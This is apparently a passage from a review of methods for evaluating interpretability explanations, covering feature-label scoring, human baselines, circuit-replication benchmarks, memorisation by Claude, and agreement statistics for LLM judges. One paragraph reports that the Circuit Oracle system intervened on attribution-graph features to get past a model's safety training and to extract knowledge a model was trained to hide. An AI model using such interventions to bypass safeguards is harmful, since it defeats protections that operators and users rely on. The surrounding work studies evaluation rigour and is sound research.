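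But the experts may have written worse labels. A label should help a reader predict what a feature does, and one with too many qualifications may be hard for both people and language models to use. The experts' label for one feature, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. If the test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the scorer must have accepted the non-activating ones more often than the activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this label was accurate in manual testing. Their broader claim that the experts' labels were better rests on the five criteria, which the experts had written the labels to satisfy. People who didn't know where each label came from could help decide between the two readings by using the labels to predict activations themselves.

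The post also suggests that the features themselves limit the scores, because many have no clear meaning that fits in a sentence. This could explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but it doesn't explain the experts' results. On the five features with the most scattered activations, the best available labels averaged 76.7% and the experts' averaged 59.5%, so the experts' labels scored well below any such limit.

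### How closely the scores follow people

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared automatic scores with human performance on a larger set of features. They consider human evaluation the gold standard, and language-model scores valid only if they correlate strongly with it.

In Parkhamchuk and Payne's human task, a person saw five short passages and no label. Four of the passages activated a feature, and the person had to pick the one that didn't. If people can do this reliably, the feature has a recognisable pattern, even if no one can put it into words. The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, and picked correctly 64% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Their accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations and lower, but still well above chance, on weaker ones. This supports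 their view that a label should account for weak activations too.

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, its accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. The scores that depend on labels had lower correlations with human accuracy, 0.77 for fuzzing and only 0.48 for detection. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes little compute and measures whether a feature's activating passages have similar meanings, using the same kind of numerical representation as the embedding score. Its correlation was 0.78 when they tuned the representation for the task and 0.42 without tuning.

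For comparison, when two people did the task on 40 of the features, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. That figure is rough because each feature had only three to five sets of passages in that check. Even in the main comparison, a person usually saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature. If someone's true accuracy is 64%, a score based on 15 sets will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation that even a perfect automatic score could reach with the human scores.

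The low correlation for detection is consistent with detection being unfair to the SPAR experts, who trailed by the most on that measure. But they also trailed by 20 points on fuzzing, which matched human performance much better. The odd-one-out task also measures how recognisable a feature is, not how good its label is. If Delphi writes a poor label for a feature with an obvious pattern, people will do well on the task but the label will get a low detection score. That would reduce the correlation even though detection had correctly identified a bad label.

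van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied a more basic problem, whether a feature gets the same score twice. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. They call a share below 0.50 poor. When they only reworded the labels, detection did well, with 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other, but fuzzing managed just 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a new random sample of activating passages from the same text, both were poor, with 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing.

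These results are hard to reconcile with the close match between fuzzing and human performance. A score with a reliability of 0.35 can't be expected to correlate above about 0.59 with any other measure, so fuzzing was probably more stable in Paulo and Belrose's study. The two teams used different models and settings.

Average scores were much steadier than scores for single features. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The SPAR averages over 27 features are therefore better evidence than the scores for "so far", which could be partly due to the passages in the sample.

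### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Researchers who study image models often ask people to judge neuron labels directly. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show crowd workers the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label describes them. The label's score is the share of those images that it fits.

Like detection with random passages, this method doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and a neuron activates only on the Dalmatians. The labels "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" each fit all of the top ten images, so all three score 100%. The raters never see the other 90 dogs, which don't activate the neuron.

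Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all the images. If *a* is the activation for an image and *c* is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't, the score is

ρ = average of (*a* − mean of *a*) × (*c* − mean of *c*) / (σ*a* × σ*c*)

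where σ is the standard deviation. In the example, "Dalmatian" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.30.

Checking a neuron's description is expensive because people have to judge whether the concept is present in every image. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking one description costs about $600 for a standard set of 50,000 photographs with three raters per image. Choosing a smaller set at random doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples. They instead favoured images that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored as likely to contain the concept. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven selection. This reached a similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

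Raters also make mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk disagreed with the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a concept, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

When several raters judge each image, a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The team used Bayes' rule, which combines the raters' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. Suppose the concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it. A majority vote counts it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 26%. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 94%. In a second version, the team took the prior for each image from SigLIP, so the evaluation combined human and machine judgement.

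The final version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), applied this to five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Each label received 540 ratings, from three raters on each of 180 images, at a cost of about $2.20. With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.21, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.15. Members of the same team developed both methods. Two newer methods based on language models scored 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these did poorly partly because they use only the strongest activations and so produce overly specific labels, while Linear Explanations is designed to fit the whole range.

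When every image had the same prior, so that only the human ratings distinguished the images, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either. Using SigLIP as the prior could have favoured Linear Explanations, because the version in the study had also learned its labels from SigLIP.

*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that people alone need about 800 ratings per label to be as accurate as SigLIP alone. The main study used 540, so human judgement without SigLIP's help would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP. This comparison used photographs of familiar things, and the dataset supplied the correct answers. Crowd workers find it harder to apply labels that require specialist knowledge, and the paper warns that a crowdsourced study might favour simpler labels. It suggests recruiting domain experts as raters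 in such cases.

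## What does it show when an automated system reproduces experts' published findings?

Checking a circuit description takes experiments on the model, because the description has to explain what each component contributes to a task, whereas a feature label only has to describe when a feature is active. Researchers often avoid these experiments by using replication-based evaluation, which tests automated systems on circuits that people have already explained. The system receives the model but not the published account, and its conclusions count as correct if they match that account. Researchers hope that a system that reproduces known findings might also explain circuits nobody has studied. A high score supports that hope only if the published findings are right and the system reached them by studying the model.

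### Finding a circuit

Researchers first used this kind of test on a simpler problem, which was to find the components that belong to a circuit without explaining them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated a network as a graph whose edges carry information between components. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the information with what the edge carries on a different prompt, one that doesn't call for the behaviour under study. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC deletes the edge. More exactly, it deletes the edge if

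D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph, D is the KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, so ACDC's precision was perfect. It also recovered all five types of component in their circuit. However, the count of 68 doesn't show how many of the published edges ACDC missed.

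The results also depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activity with activity from other prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. Someone studying a new circuit would have no known algorithm to check against, so they couldn't tell which setting to trust. Conmy and colleagues call their measures imperfect, and they left it to people to explain the components.

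### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known published finding used to test automated systems comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The explanation covers 26 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

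Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the other name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads also detect the repetition, by a different route. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the next position, and an induction head attends to that position when "John" appears again. Negative name movers lower the probability the model assigns to the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against overconfident mistakes.

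Wang and colleagues supported this account with interventions on the model. They also reported that their tests pointed to remaining gaps, so by their own assessment the standard answer key was incomplete.

### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested two automated systems on this circuit and five others.

| Task | Model | What the model has to supply | Components in the reference account |
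|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The recipient's name | 18 in 6 groups |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | The recipient's name | 14 in 7 groups |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | An end year later than the start year | 12 in 2 groups |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | The last letter of a three-letter acronym | 8 in 3 groups |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | The colour of an object mentioned earlier | 27 in 3 groups |
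| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The object in a particular box | 61 in 4 groups |

One system is an agent that runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. It studies one component at a time. It starts with example prompts and initial results, and can then request three kinds of experiment. An attention map shows which earlier tokens a head attends to. The logit lens converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token. Patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measures the change in the model's prediction. The agent's instructions require patching because the other two experiments can't show whether a component affects the prediction.

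After each round of results, the agent proposes two to five hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them, often with new prompts. It finishes by writing a description of one to three sentences. A language model then groups the components by their described functions.

The one-shot system also uses Claude Opus 4.1, but it has to explain each component from a fixed set of results. It can't run another experiment or revise its hypothesis.

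GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose descriptions match. Component assignment accuracy measures how often a system groups a component with the same other components as the human researchers did.

By these measures, both systems appeared competitive with the human experts. But the agent did no better than the one-shot system, even though it could run its own experiments. Perhaps the extra experiments weren't needed for these circuits, or perhaps a comparison with published findings can't detect what they add.

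### Errors in the answer key

Some mismatches between the systems and the experts may be due to errors by the experts. Haklay and colleagues checked a head that a published analysis had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 examples, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

They found a similar problem in entity tracking. A typical prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. In the published account, 40 heads are "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. But only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the 500 examples tested. The rates for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%.

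Head 5 in layer 24 fits the label especially badly. It attended most to the correct object in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object from the prompt. In 18% of examples, replacing its activity with activity from another prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by at least one per cent, which suggests that the head had been making that answer less likely. A system that reported this behaviour accurately would score lower for disagreeing with the experts.

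The label may still be right for the group as a whole, since a head can attend most to some other token and still carry useful information about the right object. But the label summarizes 40 heads that differ a good deal, and the evaluation applies it to each one individually. The account also lists one head, number 23 in layer 11, in three of its four groups, so a system that puts this head in only one group can match only part of the answer key. Four of the researchers who reported these problems had also worked on the original entity-tracking analysis.

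### Recall and guesswork

Mistakes in a reference account matter even more if the system being tested has already seen that account. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without giving it any experimental results or web access. It named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. Its answer, as printed in Haklay and colleagues' paper, includes every head in five of the reference account's six groups. The only extra heads are two that it wrongly places in the duplicate-token group.

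GPT-5, the judge, could also describe the circuit from memory, though less accurately. It correctly named two name movers, but it listed two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads and attributed the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. Such a judge might use its memory of a head to decide whether a description is right.

The systems' normal output gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terms. In one exception, the one-shot system described head 9 in layer 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could recite almost perfectly, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a system hasn't memorised the answer.

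Claude could also guess well without remembering anything. In every run, it said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit. It still suggested that early heads link each object to its box and that later heads find the right box and retrieve the object, which is broadly what the published analysis concluded. It wrongly placed the retrieval heads in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But this mistake would not lower its score in the evaluation, because the systems receive a list of the components and only have to describe what each one does. There are few well-studied circuits and few plausible roles for a head within each, so informed guesses will often be right.

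To find out whether the systems were relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object task. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The system receives the real results when α is 0 and only shuffled ones when α is 1. A system that reproduced the circuit from memory should do about equally well at every value of α. Across three runs at each value, both systems' accuracy hardly changed up to an α of about 0.7, then fell substantially.

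The stable part of the curve could reflect memory, or it could mean that the real pattern was still visible. Suppose the logit lens originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90. When α is 0.6, "Mary" has a probability of 0.36 and a random token has 0.54. On the next prompt, a different random token comes first, but the recipient's name is again near the top. A system that compares several prompts could still work out what the head does.

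The fall in accuracy at high noise shows that the systems used the experimental results, but not that they discovered the roles from them. Claude might have memorised the list of roles and used the evidence only to match them to heads. Shuffled evidence would then produce wrong matches, and accuracy would fall in the same way. Haklay and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't fully explain the systems' behaviour. They ran the test on one circuit, which Claude was known to have memorised, so there is no comparable curve for an unfamiliar circuit.

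An explanation that a system has memorised is as correct as the published account it copies. But memorisation undermines the inference that the system can explain new circuits, because they have no published account for it to recite.

### The same answer by different routes

Comparing only final answers leaves out a lot, as the two systems' work on head 9 in layer 9 shows. According to the published account, this head copies the recipient's name to the output. The one-shot system concluded that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and copies that name as the recipient.

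The agent reached a similar conclusion after testing several alternatives. It replaced "gave" with "talked to" and "listened to", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It reported that the head didn't respond the same way to companies, and that removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. It also claimed, without testing this, that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

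Both descriptions contain the published role, so a judge that looks only for that role has no basis for preferring either one. Neither the agent's additional tests nor its unsupported claim affects its score. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise hypotheses a key advantage, but their accuracy measures can't confirm that it is one.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't require a published account. It is the amount the model's output changes when the weights of two heads are swapped. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small.

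They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes after attending to them. Name movers and negative name movers show why both are needed. The two kinds of head have similar attention patterns but write opposite things, so exchanging only their KQ weights should change little, while exchanging their OV weights should have a larger effect. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average over the two swaps:

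distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap has no effect. The team measured each distance on 40 examples of the task.

Each grouping has a silhouette score, calculated from these distances. For each head, *a* is its average distance from the other heads in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, while a negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

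| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best run) | One-shot, mean (best run) | Correlation with expert agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
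| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

(The greater-than task isn't included. All its attention heads have the same published role, so there is no second group for comparison.)

The published groups scored well above random ones on every task, which is evidence from the model itself that the human researchers had found real structure. The published groups' scores were still low, though, and on the coloured objects task they were no better than the one-shot system's average. The two systems' scores generally averaged closer to zero and varied a lot between runs. The agent had the higher average on two tasks and the one-shot system on three, so this measure doesn't show a general advantage for the agent either.

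The last column gives Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same runs, one by silhouette score and the other by agreement with the published groups. τ is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was strong for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, weaker for three other tasks and absent for Pythia-160M, where τ was 0.03 (p = 0.81).

Haklay and colleagues take the positive correlations as a sign that the swap test captures something meaningful. This uses the expert groups to validate a measure designed to avoid relying on them. If the published groups contain mistakes, a good measure should sometimes give different results, so a low correlation could mean either that the measure is bad or that the groups are wrong.

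The swap test also evaluates only the grouping, so a system could put the right heads together and describe their function wrongly without lowering its score. The test doesn't detect memorisation, because a system that recited the published groups would get the same score as those groups. Heads in distant layers receive different inputs, so two heads with the same role might not be interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

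### Circuits with known roles

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* instead uses small models whose components have known jobs. Each model begins as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A compiler turns the program into a network, and further training makes the weights more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each component's job the same. The team wrote the reference descriptions by tracing components back to the program.

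The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. The team left out two indirect-object circuits because agents might remember the published findings. A high score means a description matches how the model was built, whether or not an expert would have reached the same conclusion.

One model outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A component in the first layer detects whether the current token is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages those signals. The team's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE found that the first component responded very differently to "x" than to other tokens. When it replaced the component's response to "x" with its response to another token, the model's output changed as if the "x" had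 been removed.

HyVE's explanation of the attention head was right that the head computes the running fraction, but wrong that it attends mainly to "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far. Without the program to consult, an evaluator could easily have accepted this mistake.

The team tested HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged all the descriptions, including their own, and the lower of their two scores counted.

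| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category (of five) | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Knowing a component's type makes its role category easier to guess. All 43 attention heads fall into two of the categories, and the other 120 components fall into the remaining three. Someone who chose the most common category for each type would be right about 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running a model. The Qwen agent's accuracy was 67%, only about three percentage points higher.

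An agent can also describe the whole task without understanding the circuit, because it sees five examples of inputs and outputs. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. The team gave the same materials to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and let it choose its own method. On a subset of 31 tasks, Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

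Testing hypotheses improved HyVE's results. When the team removed that stage, Gemini's accuracy on whole tasks fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%. GPT-5.4, which often wrote code that failed, lost only three percentage points, and Qwen lost one. This is better evidence for the value of experiments than the comparison on six published circuits, although each agent kept most of its score without testing. The team argues that an untested description shouldn't count as a mechanistic explanation even when it is correct.

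The team also tried to assess the research process directly by having two people rate whether each planned experiment would test the hypothesis. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.46 for the plans, compared with 0.80 for the final descriptions. The team therefore left the ratings of plans out of the benchmark's official measures. Scoring the process would address one of the problems that Haklay and colleagues raised, but people would first need to agree on what a good experiment looks like.

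AgenticInterpBench's circuits have fewer than two components on average and carry out tidy procedures such as counting and sorting. For a more realistic test of HyVE, the team used a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. They chose ten components, deliberately including some that seemed important but had little causal effect, and three people rated the agents' descriptions. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and one wrong. Gemini, whose component descriptions were slightly better than the others' on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

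Ten components are too few to rank the agents reliably, but the reversal suggests that benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary models. The reference descriptions were also no longer known by construction, because the team had worked them out through its own experiments. The language models were unlikely to be recalling the original paper on the circuit, which appeared after their reported training cut-offs, but later models may well have been trained on it.

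### Tests that don't use published findings

Some newer systems analyse attribution graphs, which show the features that are active on a prompt and how they influence one another. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of features and asked it to sort the features into groups, which people usually do by hand. By automated measures, the model's groups were as interpretable as those made by human annotators.

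They also used 100 prompts about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Their system produced a group for that step in 97 cases. A person can predict the step from the question alone, so this tests whether the system finds what researchers expect more than whether it would notice a model reaching the answer in an unexpected way.

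*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a set of agents that use attribution graphs to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. On three practical tasks, the system matched or outperformed specialised methods that didn't use the graphs. The tasks were detecting spurious features, extracting knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and intervening on a model to get past its safety training.

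Reciting a published circuit would be little help with these tasks, and an evaluator can check directly whether a model has revealed its secret. Success shows that the system is useful, but it doesn't show that the system's account of the model is correct. For example, changing a feature might get past a model's safety training even if the feature's label is wrong. And on any task where Tan and colleagues only matched the specialised method, the result doesn't show that the graph was needed.

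## What should an agreement rate be compared with?

An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows what rate a tool could reach without doing its job. Suppose an expert and an automated tool each judge the same 100 explanations. Each accepts 90, and their verdicts match on 84. They must then both accept the same 82 explanations and both reject the same two. The tool therefore accepts eight of the ten explanations the expert rejects, even though it agrees with the expert 84% of the time.

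### Chance

Two raters who each accept 90% of explanations will often agree even if neither reads them. Both will accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both will reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this figure:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, barely above the 0 expected by chance. If each rater had accepted only half of the explanations, the expected agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

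Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other, even if the raters are no less accurate. Suppose the tool and the expert each judge 90% of explanations correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of explanations, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. When half of the explanations are good, kappa is 0.64. When 95% are good, each rater accepts 86% of them, so the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 76% and kappa drops to 0.25. A low kappa can therefore mean that the sample had too few bad explanations to test the raters properly.

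Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance from all the raters' pooled answers, whereas kappa uses each rater's answers separately. Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing answers and ordered scales, on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. But for two raters who accept explanations at the same rate, alpha is almost identical to kappa and drops for the same reason.

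The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this fall. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on the cases they find hard, so its estimate of chance agreement is much lower. With two possible answers, the estimate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of explanations that the raters accept. In the example, the estimate is 0.18 instead of 0.82, and AC1 is 0.80.

The three statistics also treat a rule that accepts every explanation very differently.

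| Measure | Tool in the example | Rule that always accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 84% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The rule scores higher than the tool on AC1, although it can never catch a bad explanation. It scores lower than the tool on kappa and alpha, but two careful raters with a lopsided sample would also score low on those. If researchers publish the four counts behind the rate (82, 8, 8 and 2 here), readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see that the tool caught two of the ten bad explanations.

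### Trivial rules

A correction for chance accounts for how often each rater gives each answer, but a tool can have other shortcuts. The simplest way to test a shortcut is to write it as a rule and score it like any other method. The FIX benchmark included one such rule, which grouped the whole input together, and it beat every real method on the surgery images.

A program that always gives the most common answer can match expert ratings very well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives an example from SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For one of these, consistency, the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries, so a program that always answered "5" would have an accuracy of 0.89.

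A good baseline for saliency maps is to highlight the centre of every image, because photographers usually put their subject near the middle. Suppose an annotator's rectangle covers the central half of a photograph's width and height, which is a quarter of its area. A fixed rectangle over the central 60% of the width and height has an IoU of 0.25 / 0.36 = 0.69 with it, while a random quarter of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.14. A saliency method that scores 0.50 therefore does much better than random pixels but worse than the fixed rectangle. A fixed region can also score well on medical images, since the heart is in roughly the same place on most chest X-rays.

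For feature labels, the equivalent baseline is the token on which the feature activates most often. If the label "the word *papers*" predicts activations as well as a sentence written by a language model, the sentence adds no predictive value.

### Other experts

Experts disagree, so no tool can agree with all of them. Inter-expert agreement, the rate at which experts judging independently give the same answer, shows how much agreement the task allows. Saporta and colleagues used it as their benchmark, comparing heatmaps with a second group of radiologists instead of with a perfect score.

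With only two or three experts, the result can depend on which one the tool is compared with. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out task, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's scores and 0.69 with the other's. Claude would have seemed about as good a substitute as another human if the study had recruited only the first person, but worse if it had recruited only the second.

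Researchers often combine several experts' answers into a consensus, usually by majority vote, and score the tool against it. A tool can then agree with the consensus more often than the experts agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are. Suppose three experts and a tool answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Comparison | Agreement |
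|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 68% |
| The tool with one expert | 68% |
| The tool with the majority of the three experts | 74% |
| One expert with the majority of the three, including that expert's own vote | 84% |

The majority is right about 90% of the time because two experts can outvote a third who makes a mistake. The tool therefore agrees with the majority more often than with any one expert. A paper could truthfully report that the tool agrees with the experts 74% of the time while they agree with one another only 68% of the time, but this comparison would not measure the tool's skill. The last row has the opposite bias because each expert's vote helps to decide the majority. Some of the human scores in ERASER had the same bias.

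Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, when one expert is left out, a tool that always gives the majority answer agrees with at least as many of the remaining experts on any item as the left-out expert does. The two tie if that expert also gave the majority answer. Otherwise, leaving the expert out removes one vote from the expert's answer and none from the majority answer, so the tool agrees with more of the remaining experts. For numerical ratings, a tool that always gives the average rating has the same advantage.

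Such a tool would match or beat every expert in the group, but it would add nothing to what the group already knew. On questions that most of the experts get wrong, repeating their mistake would count in its favour.

### The alternative annotator test

Interpretability researchers often use a language model as a scorer or judge, and they need to decide whether it can replace a human rater. A raw agreement rate isn't enough to decide this, because there is no accepted rate at which a model becomes good enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer.

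The test leaves out one human rater at a time. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out. Whichever share is higher wins the item, and a tie counts for both. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model wins or ties, and ρ(human) the share on which the person does. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

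ρ(model) > ρ(human) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. The researcher repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The size of the allowance can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model and one expert tie 70 times, the model is closer to the other experts 12 times, and the expert is closer 18 times. Then ρ(model) is 0.82 and ρ(human) is 0.88. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance (ε) of 0.2 when the raters are experts, which means the model beats this expert (t = −2.6). With an ε of 0.1, which they recommend for crowd workers, it doesn't (t = −0.7). The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. A model that passes is therefore good enough given what it saves, but it may still be worse than the people it replaces.

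Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four language models across their ten datasets. The models passed in almost every case when ε was above 0.3, but failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05.

At the recommended settings, the results depended on the model and the question. One dataset contained images of skin lesions that six trained annotators had scored for features associated with melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none, although the two models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.73 and 0.67). All the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge that passes overall may therefore be unreliable on the question a researcher cares about.

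A trivial rule can also pass the test. On the consistency ratings in SummEval, a program that always printed "5" would pass by tying with the human rater on at least 89% of the summaries. Mistral 7B, a small model that rated most summaries 5, won or tied against a human on consistency 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority answer is. Only 2% of the summaries had a majority rating of 1, so each of those would count about 45 times as much as one with a majority rating of 5.

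#### A version for incomplete panels

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one at random with the model's answer and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the evidence shows that alpha hasn't fallen by more than a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the gap is 0.40 and the permitted fall is 0.04.

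Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. In 49 of those 71, alpha was higher with the model on the panel than with humans alone. They suggest that in such cases the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. But a model that leans towards the majority answer will also raise agreement. For studies in which differences between raters matter, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which fails a model that makes the panel too consistent.

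The correct labels were known for one dataset of small photographs, so the team could check whether the test picked the right models. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

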